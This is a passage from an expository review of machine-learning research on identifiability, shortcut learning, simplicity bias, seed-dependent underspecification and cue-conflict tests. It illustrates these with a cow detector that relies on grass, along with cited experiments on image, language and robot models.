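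Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data by measuring how much of the variance in the true variables a linear map could recover. With five hidden variables and 100 classes, it recovered 99.8%. This fell to 82.1% with 20 hidden variables and to 65.5% with five variables in very tight clusters, although both cases satisfied the assumptions. Recovery was 99.6% with normal distributions, which violate the assumptions. In practice, then, meeting the assumptions was neither sufficient nor necessary for good recovery. On real photographs, probes did better than chance at predicting most of the factors that human annotators had marked, such as texture and shape. The researchers concede that these factors are probably not the true hidden variables. Some, such as brightness, could be predicted even from untrained networks.

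### Recovering only the chosen concepts

Designers seldom need every hidden variable. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) define a simple concept, such as redness or size, as a direction a in the hidden space. A picture with hidden variables z has the concept to the degree a·z. The designers have one general data set and several others that they made by filtering it, for instance by keeping only pictures of dark red objects.

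Recovering n such concepts typically takes n + 2 data sets, however many other hidden variables there are. Five concepts among 1,000 hidden variables would take seven data sets, while most earlier theorems would need about 1,000. The theorem assumes that different hidden values give different data, that the concepts point in independent directions, and that the filtering has normally distributed errors. For any two concepts, some data set must also be filtered by the first but not the second, and vice versa. If "cow" and "grass" are two of the concepts, the designers need one set chosen for cows whatever the background and another chosen for grass whatever the animal.

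The proof again compares log-probabilities, this time between a filtered data set and the general one. The difference is quadratic in the concept values, and differentiating it leads to linear equations that are solvable if the data sets are varied enough. This determines each concept's values up to order, scale and a constant shift. In simulations with two to four concepts, a linear map recovered 94% to 99% of the variance in the true values.

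Rajendran and colleagues also applied their framework to language models, but there they assumed, rather than proved, that the model had already learned to encode truth along a direction, citing earlier experiments and the diversity of its training text. They then shifted the internal activity of LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, in directions computed from pairs of true and false answers. This raised its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 25.7% to 29.5%. The gain is some evidence that the directions are related to truthful answers, but it doesn't show that the training of language models meets the theorem's conditions.

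### Exactly minimal loss and merely low loss

The theorems about classifiers assume that the loss is exactly minimal, but training stops at a loss that is merely low. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that models with nearly minimal loss need not have nearly the same representation.

The log loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while the theorems use the ratios between the probabilities of all the answers. Suppose a picture shows a truck. One model gives "truck" a probability of 99.99%, "ship" almost all of the rest and "horse" about one in a hundred million. Another model swaps the values for "ship" and "horse". Both have a loss of 0.0001 on this picture. But the logarithm of the ratio of "ship" to "horse" is about 9.2 in the first model and −9.2 in the second, and the equations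 that determine the representation use this logarithm.

Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models in this way. In the first model's representation, the pictures of each class form a cluster. The second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement. As the weights g(y) grow, both models become more confident and their probabilities converge. In one series, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the average correlation between the best-matching linear combinations of the two representations stayed at about 0.001. It would be 1 if a linear map related them.

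When every picture has just one correct label, no model of this kind reaches the minimum loss. A loss of zero would require giving the correct label a probability of exactly 1, which the formula never does for finite weights. Training can only approach the minimum, and it can do so with very different representations.

In practice the effect is probably milder. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. The average correlation was 0.55. This pair only loosely illustrates the theorem, because a loss of 1.19 is far from minimal and the divergence between the two models was over 1.1. In other experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations.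 A different arrangement also doesn't necessarily mean that a concept is missing, since trucks had their own cluster in both networks.

Nielsen and colleagues also propose a stricter distance between models that takes the improbable answers into account. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation and a dissimilarity of 1 means unrelated. With two dimensions, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25. For the CIFAR-10 pair, the distance was about 1.55.

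### Wrong concepts at zero loss

A model can also reach zero loss with the wrong concepts. The clearest cases come from neurosymbolic systems, in which a network predicts named concepts from the input and a fixed logical rule derives the answer from them. Concept bottleneck models similarly predict named concepts first. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call it a *reasoning shortcut* when a model gets the concepts wrong but still reaches the right answers.

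A network reads two handwritten bits, each 0 or 1, and a rule computes their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Only the XOR has a label. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, bits that differ still differ, so every XOR is right and the loss is zero. An engineer then reuses the same readings to compute AND, which is 1 only if both bits are 1.

| True bits | Network's reading | True XOR | XOR from reading | True AND | AND from reading |
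|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the four pairs are equally likely, AND is right half the time. An engineer who always answered 0 would be right three-quarters of the time.

Under many identifiability theorems, this inversion counts as harmless because it only changes the sign and adds a constant. It is harmless if someone checks afterwards which value means what, or trains a new AND classifier on the readings, but here it does damage because the engineer trusts the names. Marconato and colleagues think this mistake is easy to make, because in ordinary logic programming the symbols do mean what the programmer intended.

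The number of shortcuts depends on whether the network reads the two bits separately or together. If it applies the same reader to each bit separately, there are only four possible readers: correct, inverted, always 0 and always 1. The last two get the XOR wrong for half the pairs, so only the correct and inverted readers reach zero loss, and a single labelled bit would be enough to rule out the inverted one. If the network reads both bits together, it can replace each pair with either of the two pairs that have the same XOR. That gives 2⁴ = 16 readings with zero loss, only one of them correct.

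The contrast is greater with three bits. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) counts 4⁸ = 65,536 zero-loss solutions for a network that reads all three together. If the network instead applies the same reader to each bit separately, only the correct solution remains, because inverting all three bits also flips their XOR. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) reports that a system trained on the three-bit task learned wrong readings. Adding a loss term that rewarded reconstructing the input did not prevent this, because a wrong reading can preserve all the information in the bits.

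Marconato and colleagues describe a more dangerous case. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. During training, it can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, since both require it to stop. Engineers later add a rule that in an emergency the car may proceed if there are no pedestrians. In an emergency, the car then classifies a person in its path as a red light, detects no pedestrian, and drives on.

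The common cause of shortcuts is a symmetry in the rule. XOR doesn't change when both bits flip, and "pedestrian or red light" doesn't change when its two parts are swapped. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) therefore treats the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, which means finding every assignment that obeys a set of conditions. In one example, an addition task, a network can swap the digits 1 and 2 without breaking any condition.

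### Which assumptions a practitioner can check

Engineers can check some of the conditions just by counting. They can compare the number of possible answers with the size of the last representation, and compute whether the weight differences point in enough independent directions. They can also check whether they have enough data sets or settings, and whether each concept varies without the others. Before training, they can list every interpretation of a small set of named concepts that satisfies the rule.

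If a network is retrained and the two resulting networks have equally low losses but representations that no linear map relates, the loss has not fixed the representation. Finding a linear map does not show that the networks learned the intended concept, since both may still rely on grass to recognise cows.

Designers will find it harder to judge whether the loss is close enough to its minimum. If the labels are uncertain, they don't know the minimum. If the labels are certain, they know the minimum is zero, but Nielsen and colleagues' result means that no nonzero loss, however small, guarantees by itself that the model has learned the concept. Their stricter distance can compare two trained models, but using it to compare a trained model with the true process would require knowing the true probabilities.

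The assumption that different hidden values give different pictures is often false. A calf near the camera can look much like a cow farther away, so a photograph may not determine the animal's size. A hedge can also hide the animal altogether.

The remaining assumptions, such as independence within each setting or clusters of a particular shape, concern variables that nobody observes. To test these assumptions, the designers would have to measure those variables in a sample of pictures. They could also use the measurements to train a probe and test whether the representation contains the concept, without relying on the theorem.

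## Which of the well-fitting solutions training tends to find

The identifiability theorems cover few ordinary classifiers and are unlikely to cover a cow detector with two possible answers. When many solutions have the same loss, the training method's inductive bias determines which one it finds. Gradient descent works step by step, so a feature that lowers the loss quickly has an advantage over one that would lower it just as far but more slowly.

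### How one feature gets ahead

Suppose that background and shape both indicate the right class in every training picture. Write each as +1 for "cow" and −1 for "no cow". The background fills more of the picture, so let it enter the model at three times the strength. A minimal model then gives the answer

a = 3w₁b + w₂s,

where b is the background, s is the shape, and the weights w₁ and w₂ start at zero. The right answer is +1 or −1, and the loss is the squared error.

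Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its input, so w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂. Since w₁ also multiplies the stronger input, the background's contribution to the answer grows nine times as fast as the shape's. Training ends when the two contributions add up to the right answer, with 0.9 from the background and 0.1 from the shape. For a cow on a beach, the model gives −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, which means "no cow". A model with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 also has zero loss and classifies this cow correctly, but training doesn't reach it because the background's contribution removes the error that would have increased w₂ further.

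Networks are less likely to learn complicated features for a similar reason. A network needs few adjustments to use a feature if one threshold on it separates the classes, but takes longer to learn a feature that requires several units to work together. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites work by Rahaman and colleagues in which networks learned smoothly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

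A network can learn a shortcut first and still come to rely mainly on the intended feature. Li, Gai and Zhang trained networks to separate digits below 5 from the rest in Colored-MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits. The networks learned the colour, a shortcut, almost at once, but the digit became dominant later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut bias, and training on smaller batches weakened it. Li, Gai and Zhang's theory of the batch-size effect is that gradient descent on the full data set favours the shortcut, while descent on small random batches favours the intended feature. However, the theory assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature, which is much of what needs explaining.

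### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration that the preference can be extreme. It counts a feature as simpler if a boundary using that feature alone can separate the classes with fewer straight pieces. The paper's artificial data had 50 features, each sufficient for perfect accuracy. The simplest was positive for one class and negative for the other. Along each of the other 49, the two classes alternated in five bands, so no single threshold could separate them.

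To find out which features the trained networks used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the banded features at once didn't change the labels the networks predicted and left their confidence essentially unchanged. The result held even with 249 banded features and only one simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature, though, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy.

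The same thing happened with images. Each picture showed a handwritten digit above a small photograph, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

In these experiments both kinds of feature predicted the labels perfectly, so a network could minimise the loss using either. Shah and colleagues then weakened the simple feature so that it predicted only 95% of labels, while each banded feature (now with seven bands) still predicted all of them. One typical network labelled 99.8% of the training examples correctly but only 94.9% of new ones, and shuffling the simple feature reduced its accuracy to 50%. It had evidently relied on the simple feature and memorised most of the exceptions in the training set. A search over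 learning rates, batch sizes and other settings found no network that avoided this. Training can therefore miss a concept that predicts every label, even when using it would improve accuracy on new examples.

It is harder to say how far this carries over to photographs, because nobody can list the features of a photograph or count the pieces in their boundaries. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data for this reason. They give a general definition of simplicity bias and a proof of it for networks with one hidden layer. Many researchers also credit simplicity bias with making networks generalise at all, since it steers them away from memorising and from rules like "grue". Whether the bias helps or harms depends on whether the intended concept is simpler than any shortcut that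 also fits the data.

### Predictive features and available ones

Simplicity is only one of the things that make a feature easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data with an intended feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often, and made the shortcut more available by amplifying it. They compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier. This comparison matters because the best classifier may also use a shortcut, as the example of shape and background showed.

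When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification of the shortcut, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear models. This is consistent with the minimal model above, which was also linear, because that model's two features never disagreed. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the features sometimes disagree, so a linear model has a single best set of weights, and training can reach it however strong each input is.

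Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. For a feature with amplification a, let μ be the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. By this formula, the network is more sensitive to the less accurate feature when that feature's amplification is more than 1.24 times the other's. The formula doesn't give the size of the difference in sensitivity, which first appears in a ninth derivative and so may be tiny near the threshold. The derivation also uses several approximations.

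In pictures, enlarging a feature is the natural counterpart of amplifying it. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. When the circle was four times as large as the square, ResNet-18, a standard network, relied too much on the circle's colour even if the square's was the better guide. They found the same pattern in Waterbirds, a data set in which birds appear against land or water. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell far more than the best classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on those pictures.

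However, predictivity and availability are not fully independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label. Its measure also failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another, so a designer who removes the most available shortcut may still be left with a second one.

### What the random seed decides

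A random seed fixes a model's starting weights and often the order of its training examples, and designers rarely have a reason to prefer one seed to another. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

In the main experiment on images, the researchers trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over 20 times as large. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated photographs. On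 ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, two copies gave different answers for 51% of pictures, compared with 16% for ordinary held-out photographs.

Pixelation lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 points, but the copies differed from one another by only a few points. Most of the failure therefore comes from something all the copies share, such as the architecture or the training data, rather than from the seed. Even the best of the 50 copies would not recognise pixelated objects well.

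The same researchers found the problem in medical models too. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set, even after the researchers allowed for having fewer pictures from that camera. Two copies whose probabilities were similarly reliable for every familiar camera produced quite different probabilities for the new one.

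Later work suggests that the importance of the seed depends on the task and the measure:

- *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates how an average can hide disagreement with two language models that are both 60% accurate but share only 20% of their predictions. This is the smallest overlap possible at that accuracy.
- *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another.
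- *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how often one can prove that no small change to an input alters the answer. For handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 0.97. For the Mars Frost data set, the correlation was as low as 0.31.
- *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found little variation in grammar. Across 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and model configuration, the best and worst of three seeds differed by a median of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The phenomena with larger differences also tended to have low accuracy.

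The grammar result rests on only three seeds, but it is a useful warning against assuming that chance decides everything a network learns.

### When training finds the abstract rule

Some networks learn abstract rules from ambiguous data, so surface features don't have a permanent advantage. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string either satisfied both of two rules or broke both. The first rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the second requires them to be properly nested as well. The string "())(" has matching counts but wrong nesting, so it satisfies only the first rule.

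All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. On strings where the two rules gave different answers, most networks fell into two clusters, one following the counting rule and the other the nesting rule. One-layer networks never learned nesting. Two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule, and nesting was more common with two layers. *Weight decay*, a common setting that keeps weights small, favoured nesting in two-layer networks and counting in the others. Which rule is "simplest" therefore depended on the network, much as Goodman said it depends on the language.

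A third, small cluster is harder to explain. These networks classified the unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone, a rule that would have misclassified half of the negative training examples. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, a network can stop using a shortcut where it raises the training loss and still use it elsewhere.

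Which solution training tends to find also depends on how much it changes the network's internal features. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, studied how networks judge whether two inputs are the same. Each input was a list of random numbers, and the test used lists that had not appeared in training. A unit can apply weights w to the first list, z₁, and −w to the second, z₂, so that it computes w·z₁ − w·z₂. This is zero whenever the lists are identical, whatever numbers they contain. If such units count as evidence for "different", and units with equal weights for both lists count as evidence for "same", four units are enough to classify every identical pair correctly. If the evidence for "different" is given ten times the weight, the four units also classify about 94% of the different pairs correctly.

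In the *rich* regime, where training changes the internal features a lot, networks learned weights of this kind from few examples and did equally well with long and short lists. In the *lazy* regime, where the internal features stay close to their random starting values, networks needed far more training lists, and their performance depended on list length. Designers can influence the regime, for example through the scale of the initial weights. But the task contained no easy shortcut competing with sameness, so the experiment doesn't show whether richer learning would help a network that could use grass instead. Feature learning did not prevent Shah and colleagues' networks from learning the wrong features.

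### The case for convergence on human concepts

Most of these experiments use small networks, a single narrow task and data built to be ambiguous. Someone who expects networks to learn human concepts can reply that shortcuts work less well in the real world. If a model has to predict many things about cows, such as how they move, what they eat and how people describe them, detecting grass soon stops being enough. Several lines of evidence support this view.

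*Transfer learning*, the reuse of trained networks that Freiesleben takes as a sign of general features, is the most practical. Engineers usually replace the network's final layer, train the new layer on a small dataset for the new task, and measure the network's accuracy and how much new data it needs.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human labels or human games. A study by McGrath and colleagues, quoted by AI Impacts, measured how well probes could predict human concepts, such as which side has more material and how safe the king is, at different layers and stages of training. The probes predicted many of these concepts more accurately as the program improved, although nothing in its training referred to them.

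The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, developed by the researcher John Wentworth, offers a reason why this might happen generally. Very few details of a cow matter to anything far away. The position of each hair affects almost nothing across the field, but summaries of the animal, such as its species, size and health, affect the pasture, the farmer and the milk supply. If the world itself determines which summaries matter at a distance, any system that predicts the world efficiently should find roughly the same ones. This is a conjecture, supported so far mainly by mathematical arguments about idealised systems.

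In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the related *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. To test it, they took captioned pictures and measured how much each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model's representation overlapped with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model's. The overlap was greater for language models that predicted text better. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger models are more likely to find one that works for many, and that simplicity bias pushes different models towards the same one. On this argument, the bias that led Shah and colleagues' networks to the digit would help models learn the statistical structure of reality.

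In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues asked a language model and a model that handles both images and text which of three objects was the odd one out. From 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 objects, they derived 66 dimensions that predicted the models' choices. Many of these dimensions corresponded to categories or properties that people recognise, and the similarities between objects resembled those derived from human judgements. Reliance on shortcuts would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

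### What similarity leaves open

A network can give the intended answers and still be badly organised inside. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues argued this in 2025, calling the problem *fractured entangled representation*. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture by computing a colour for every position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing among random variations. Others learned to draw the same pictures by gradient descent. In a Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth. In the networks trained by gradient descent, similar changes tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. Their representation was fractured, because separate parts of the network handled what should have been one concept, and entangled, because unrelated concepts interfered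 with one another.

Kumar and colleagues' result shows that the same output can come from very different internal organisation, so good answers are not enough to infer that a model's concepts are well organised. The result is weak evidence about large models, because a network that draws only one picture does not have to generalise, while a model trained on millions of pictures gains more from reusing a concept.

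The measurements behind claims of convergence are also open to doubt. In Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models, the overlap reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours, and they acknowledge that its significance is unclear. If one compares ten neighbours among a thousand pictures, unrelated models would score about 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance, though most neighbours still differ.

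Other measures can exaggerate similarity. Suppose two networks are compared on 500 pictures, and the first network's representation has 1,000 entries. Unless those entries are degenerate, a linear map can convert them exactly into any other representation of the same pictures, including random numbers. A high score is therefore evidence of similarity only if the map also works on new pictures, or if the score clearly exceeds the one for unrelated representations, which tends to rise with the size of the network. Most measures also average over pictures, so two networks that differ only on beach cows will look almost identical if beach cows are rare. Conversely, a low score doesn't show that two networks behave differently, because Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly identical outputs can come from unrelated representations.

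The most important limitation, which remains even if the measurements are right, is that a human concept need not be the *intended* concept. Freiesleben describes experiments in which image networks relied on red to recognise fire engines and associated aprons with women. Redness and womanhood are human concepts, but using them in these ways is still a shortcut. Grass is a natural abstraction too, since it affects the farmer and the milk supply as much as the cow does. Convergence makes a network more likely to have a variable for cows, but it gives little reason to expect the label "cow" to depend on that variable alone.

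### How far more data and more tasks narrow the choice

Training a network on more tasks can change which rule it learns, even when those tasks provide no direct evidence about the rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained networks to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, while another rule moves the first auxiliary verb. The two rules move different verbs in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", but the training questions included only sentences where both rules give the same result.

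The researchers then added a second task, copying statements unchanged. When the copied statements had clauses in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does, the networks strongly favoured the correct rule for questions. When the clauses came only at the end, or when there was no copying task, none of the 50 seeds led to the correct rule. In all three conditions, every network scored 100% on held-out questions. Copying a sentence does not show which verb to move, so a network could have combined perfect copying with the wrong rule for questions. The extra task presumably made sentence structure useful, which made the correct rule easier to learn.

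What the training data contained also affected how much the outcome depended on chance. When the data mixed sentence types, some runs settled on one rule and others kept switching between the two throughout training, while their accuracy on familiar questions stayed stable. Every run that settled ended with either 100% or 0% accuracy on the new questions. When a tenth of the copied statements favoured the wrong rule, the random seed determined which of these scores a stable run reached.

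Evidence from larger image models is encouraging but mixed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* compares the 50 copies of ResNet-50 with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that was first trained on the very large JFT-300M collection. The BiT copies shared this first stage and differed only in how they were then adapted to ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

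| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT did much better on every test, but it used both more data and a larger network, so their effects can't be separated. The copies' accuracies were closer together on pixelated pictures but further apart on pictures with changed contrast and on ObjectNet. Together, more data and a larger network therefore improved performance on unfamiliar pictures but did not consistently reduce the variation due to chance.

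More data narrows the choice only if it includes examples where the features predict different labels. A million more photographs of cows on pasture would not make the grass rule fit any worse, and neither would a second task where grass works equally well, such as predicting whether a picture comes from a farm. One hundred photographs of cows on beaches could help more, because the grass rule would get them wrong. New tasks also cannot correct labels that are wrong in the same way across all of them.

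Pretraining on varied data may also just postpone the choice between concepts that fit the labels. Suppose it gives a network separate variables for cows and grass. If engineers then fine-tune the network using only pasture photographs, the labels again fit both variables, and gradient descent will favour whichever is more available. "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports an effect of this kind in BERT, an early language model. Across five pretrained copies, each fine-tuned with 20 different seeds, the models' reliance on gender stereotypes varied with both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. A better representation makes the intended concept easier to select, but the fine-tuning data still have to favour it over the alternatives.

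## Testing on inputs where the concept and its shortcuts disagree

However a cow detector was trained, anyone who has to approve it needs to know what it responds to. The most direct check from outside is to give it pictures in which cows and grass come apart. Doing this carefully takes six steps:

1. State the concept precisely enough that people can sort cases by it. Does a bronze cow count, or a bison? If two careful people disagree about a picture, the model's answer to it proves little.
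2. List other features that might predict the label, such as grass, fences or the type of camera.
3. Look in the training data to see which of these features really do predict it.
4. For each one that does, build a cue-conflict test.
5. Count correct answers and shortcut-following answers separately.
6. Report the accuracy for the worst group of cases, not just the average.

A conflict test needs controls. A detector that misses a cow on a beach may rely on grass, or it may perform poorly on beach images in general. Images of meadows without cows help to separate these explanations, because a detector that relies on grass will falsely detect cows in them, and difficulty with beach images would not explain that error.

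### Looking for shortcuts in the data

People who know how a data set was made can guess many of its shortcuts, but there are also mechanical ways to find them. One is the *partial-input baseline*, a model that receives too little of each input to work out the answer legitimately. If it does well anyway, the data contain a shortcut.

The classic case is natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The task requires both sentences, but popular data sets let models predict the answer from only one, as Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues reported in 2018 that a simple classifier shown only the second sentence was right for about 67% of examples in SNLI, a standard data set, compared with about 34% for always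 giving the most common answer. The people who wrote the sentences had often used negations to invent contradictions, so a word like "nobody" became a clue to the label.

The same check works for images. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks that can only add up evidence from small patches of a photograph. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an animal's outline, the network's top five predictions included the right label for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.5% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. A network can therefore predict most ImageNet labels, at least roughly, without using an object's overall shape.

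A natural way to check whether a robot follows written instructions is to leave them out. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision Overrides Language* with *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of trials with instructions and 69.1% without them. In the part of LIBERO about picking up particular objects, success barely changed (98.4% with instructions and 98.2% without), because the scene in effect indicated the task. In another part, where the same scene is used for many different tasks, success fell from 97.9% to 10.0%.

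A high score from a partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but a model with the full input might not use it. The baseline also can't detect shortcuts that depend on both parts of the input. In language inference, for example, a model might answer "implies" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. Word overlap can't be measured from one sentence alone. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues tested for this shortcut with pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Models that did well on ordinary examples mostly answered, wrongly, that the first sentence implied the second.

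### Holding out whole data sets

Some shortcuts are hard to name in advance because they lie in the overall style of a data set. Testers can look for these by training a model on several data sets and testing it on one left out of training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this method to classifiers that detect attacks on chatbots, such as messages with hidden instructions. Of the 18 data sets used, several contained only attacks and several others only harmless text, including emails from the energy company Enron, so a classifier could often get the label right just by recognising the source.

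Fomin measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Classifiers that took a Llama model's internal activity as input had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every collection contributes to both training and testing. The AUC fell to 0.912 when each collection in turn was left out of training. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. The drop also varied widely between collections, with accuracy falling from 97.9% to 96.7% on one and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another.

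The drop measures how much performance depends on familiar sources, but it doesn't identify the cause. A separate classifier identified the source of a text with 96.6% accuracy, which shows that the shortcut was available. However, when Fomin removed 14 internal features that looked like shortcuts, the AUC hardly changed, so he does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Some of the collections left out of training may have contained kinds of attack that were missing from the training data.

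### Controlling for length

Length is among the easiest shortcuts to check, since a program can count words. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) examined a collection of Urdu news in which fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. A language model trained on it classified 92.9% of held-out articles correctly. Haroon then applied the model to a second collection, half real and half fake, where both kinds averaged roughly 160 to 170 words, and it labelled 99.7% of the articles fake.

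This is what one would expect of a model that treats long articles as fake, but other explanations are possible. For example, the first collection is mostly about politics, while the second includes many articles about cricket and film. Haroon also trained a model on articles from the first collection cut to 50 words, and its F1 score, a measure that combines two kinds of error, fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. This is weak evidence either way, because real articles averaged 35 words to begin with, so the cut left some difference in length, and a retrained model may have switched to other features. A more informative test would keep the original model, shorten the articles in the *second* collection to 35 words and check whether the model starts classifying them as real.

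The paper also illustrates why one should look at the raw counts. It reports an average F1 score of 0.005 for the model on the second collection, which is inconsistent with the reported accuracy of 50.1%. Based on the counts, 0.005 is about the score for the "real" articles alone, and the average over both classes would be about 0.34. The printed score makes the model look far worse than guessing, when it did about as well as guessing.

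Haroon's English data contain a cruder shortcut. In one collection, all the real articles came from the news agency Reuters and all the fake ones from a set of flagged websites. Simple classifiers based on word counts reached a perfect score there. Judging truth is hard, so a perfect score from such a simple method suggests that something other than truth may separate the classes.

### Texture against shape

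The best-known cue-conflict test checks whether image networks recognise objects by their shape or their texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images from 16 categories, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. They then measured how often people and networks named the shape, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

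People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers and ResNet-50 in 22.1%. ResNet-50's architecture did not prevent it from relying on shape. When it was trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, it chose the shape in 81% of them.

For some years researchers widely took this as proof that convolutional networks (CNNs), the type that ResNet-50 belongs to, see texture rather than shape. Later work has weakened that conclusion by finding fault with the test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, raise three objections:

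- The score is a ratio, so it conceals how much the model recognises at all. A model that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%.
- Many of the pictures are unclear. When CNNs could choose among all their labels, they named the right shape in only 4% of pictures and the right texture in 21%. People also agreed poorly about which textures they were seeing.
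- The test considers only some of the labels. If a model's first guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but "rabbit" is not on the list, the test credits it with recognising a cat.

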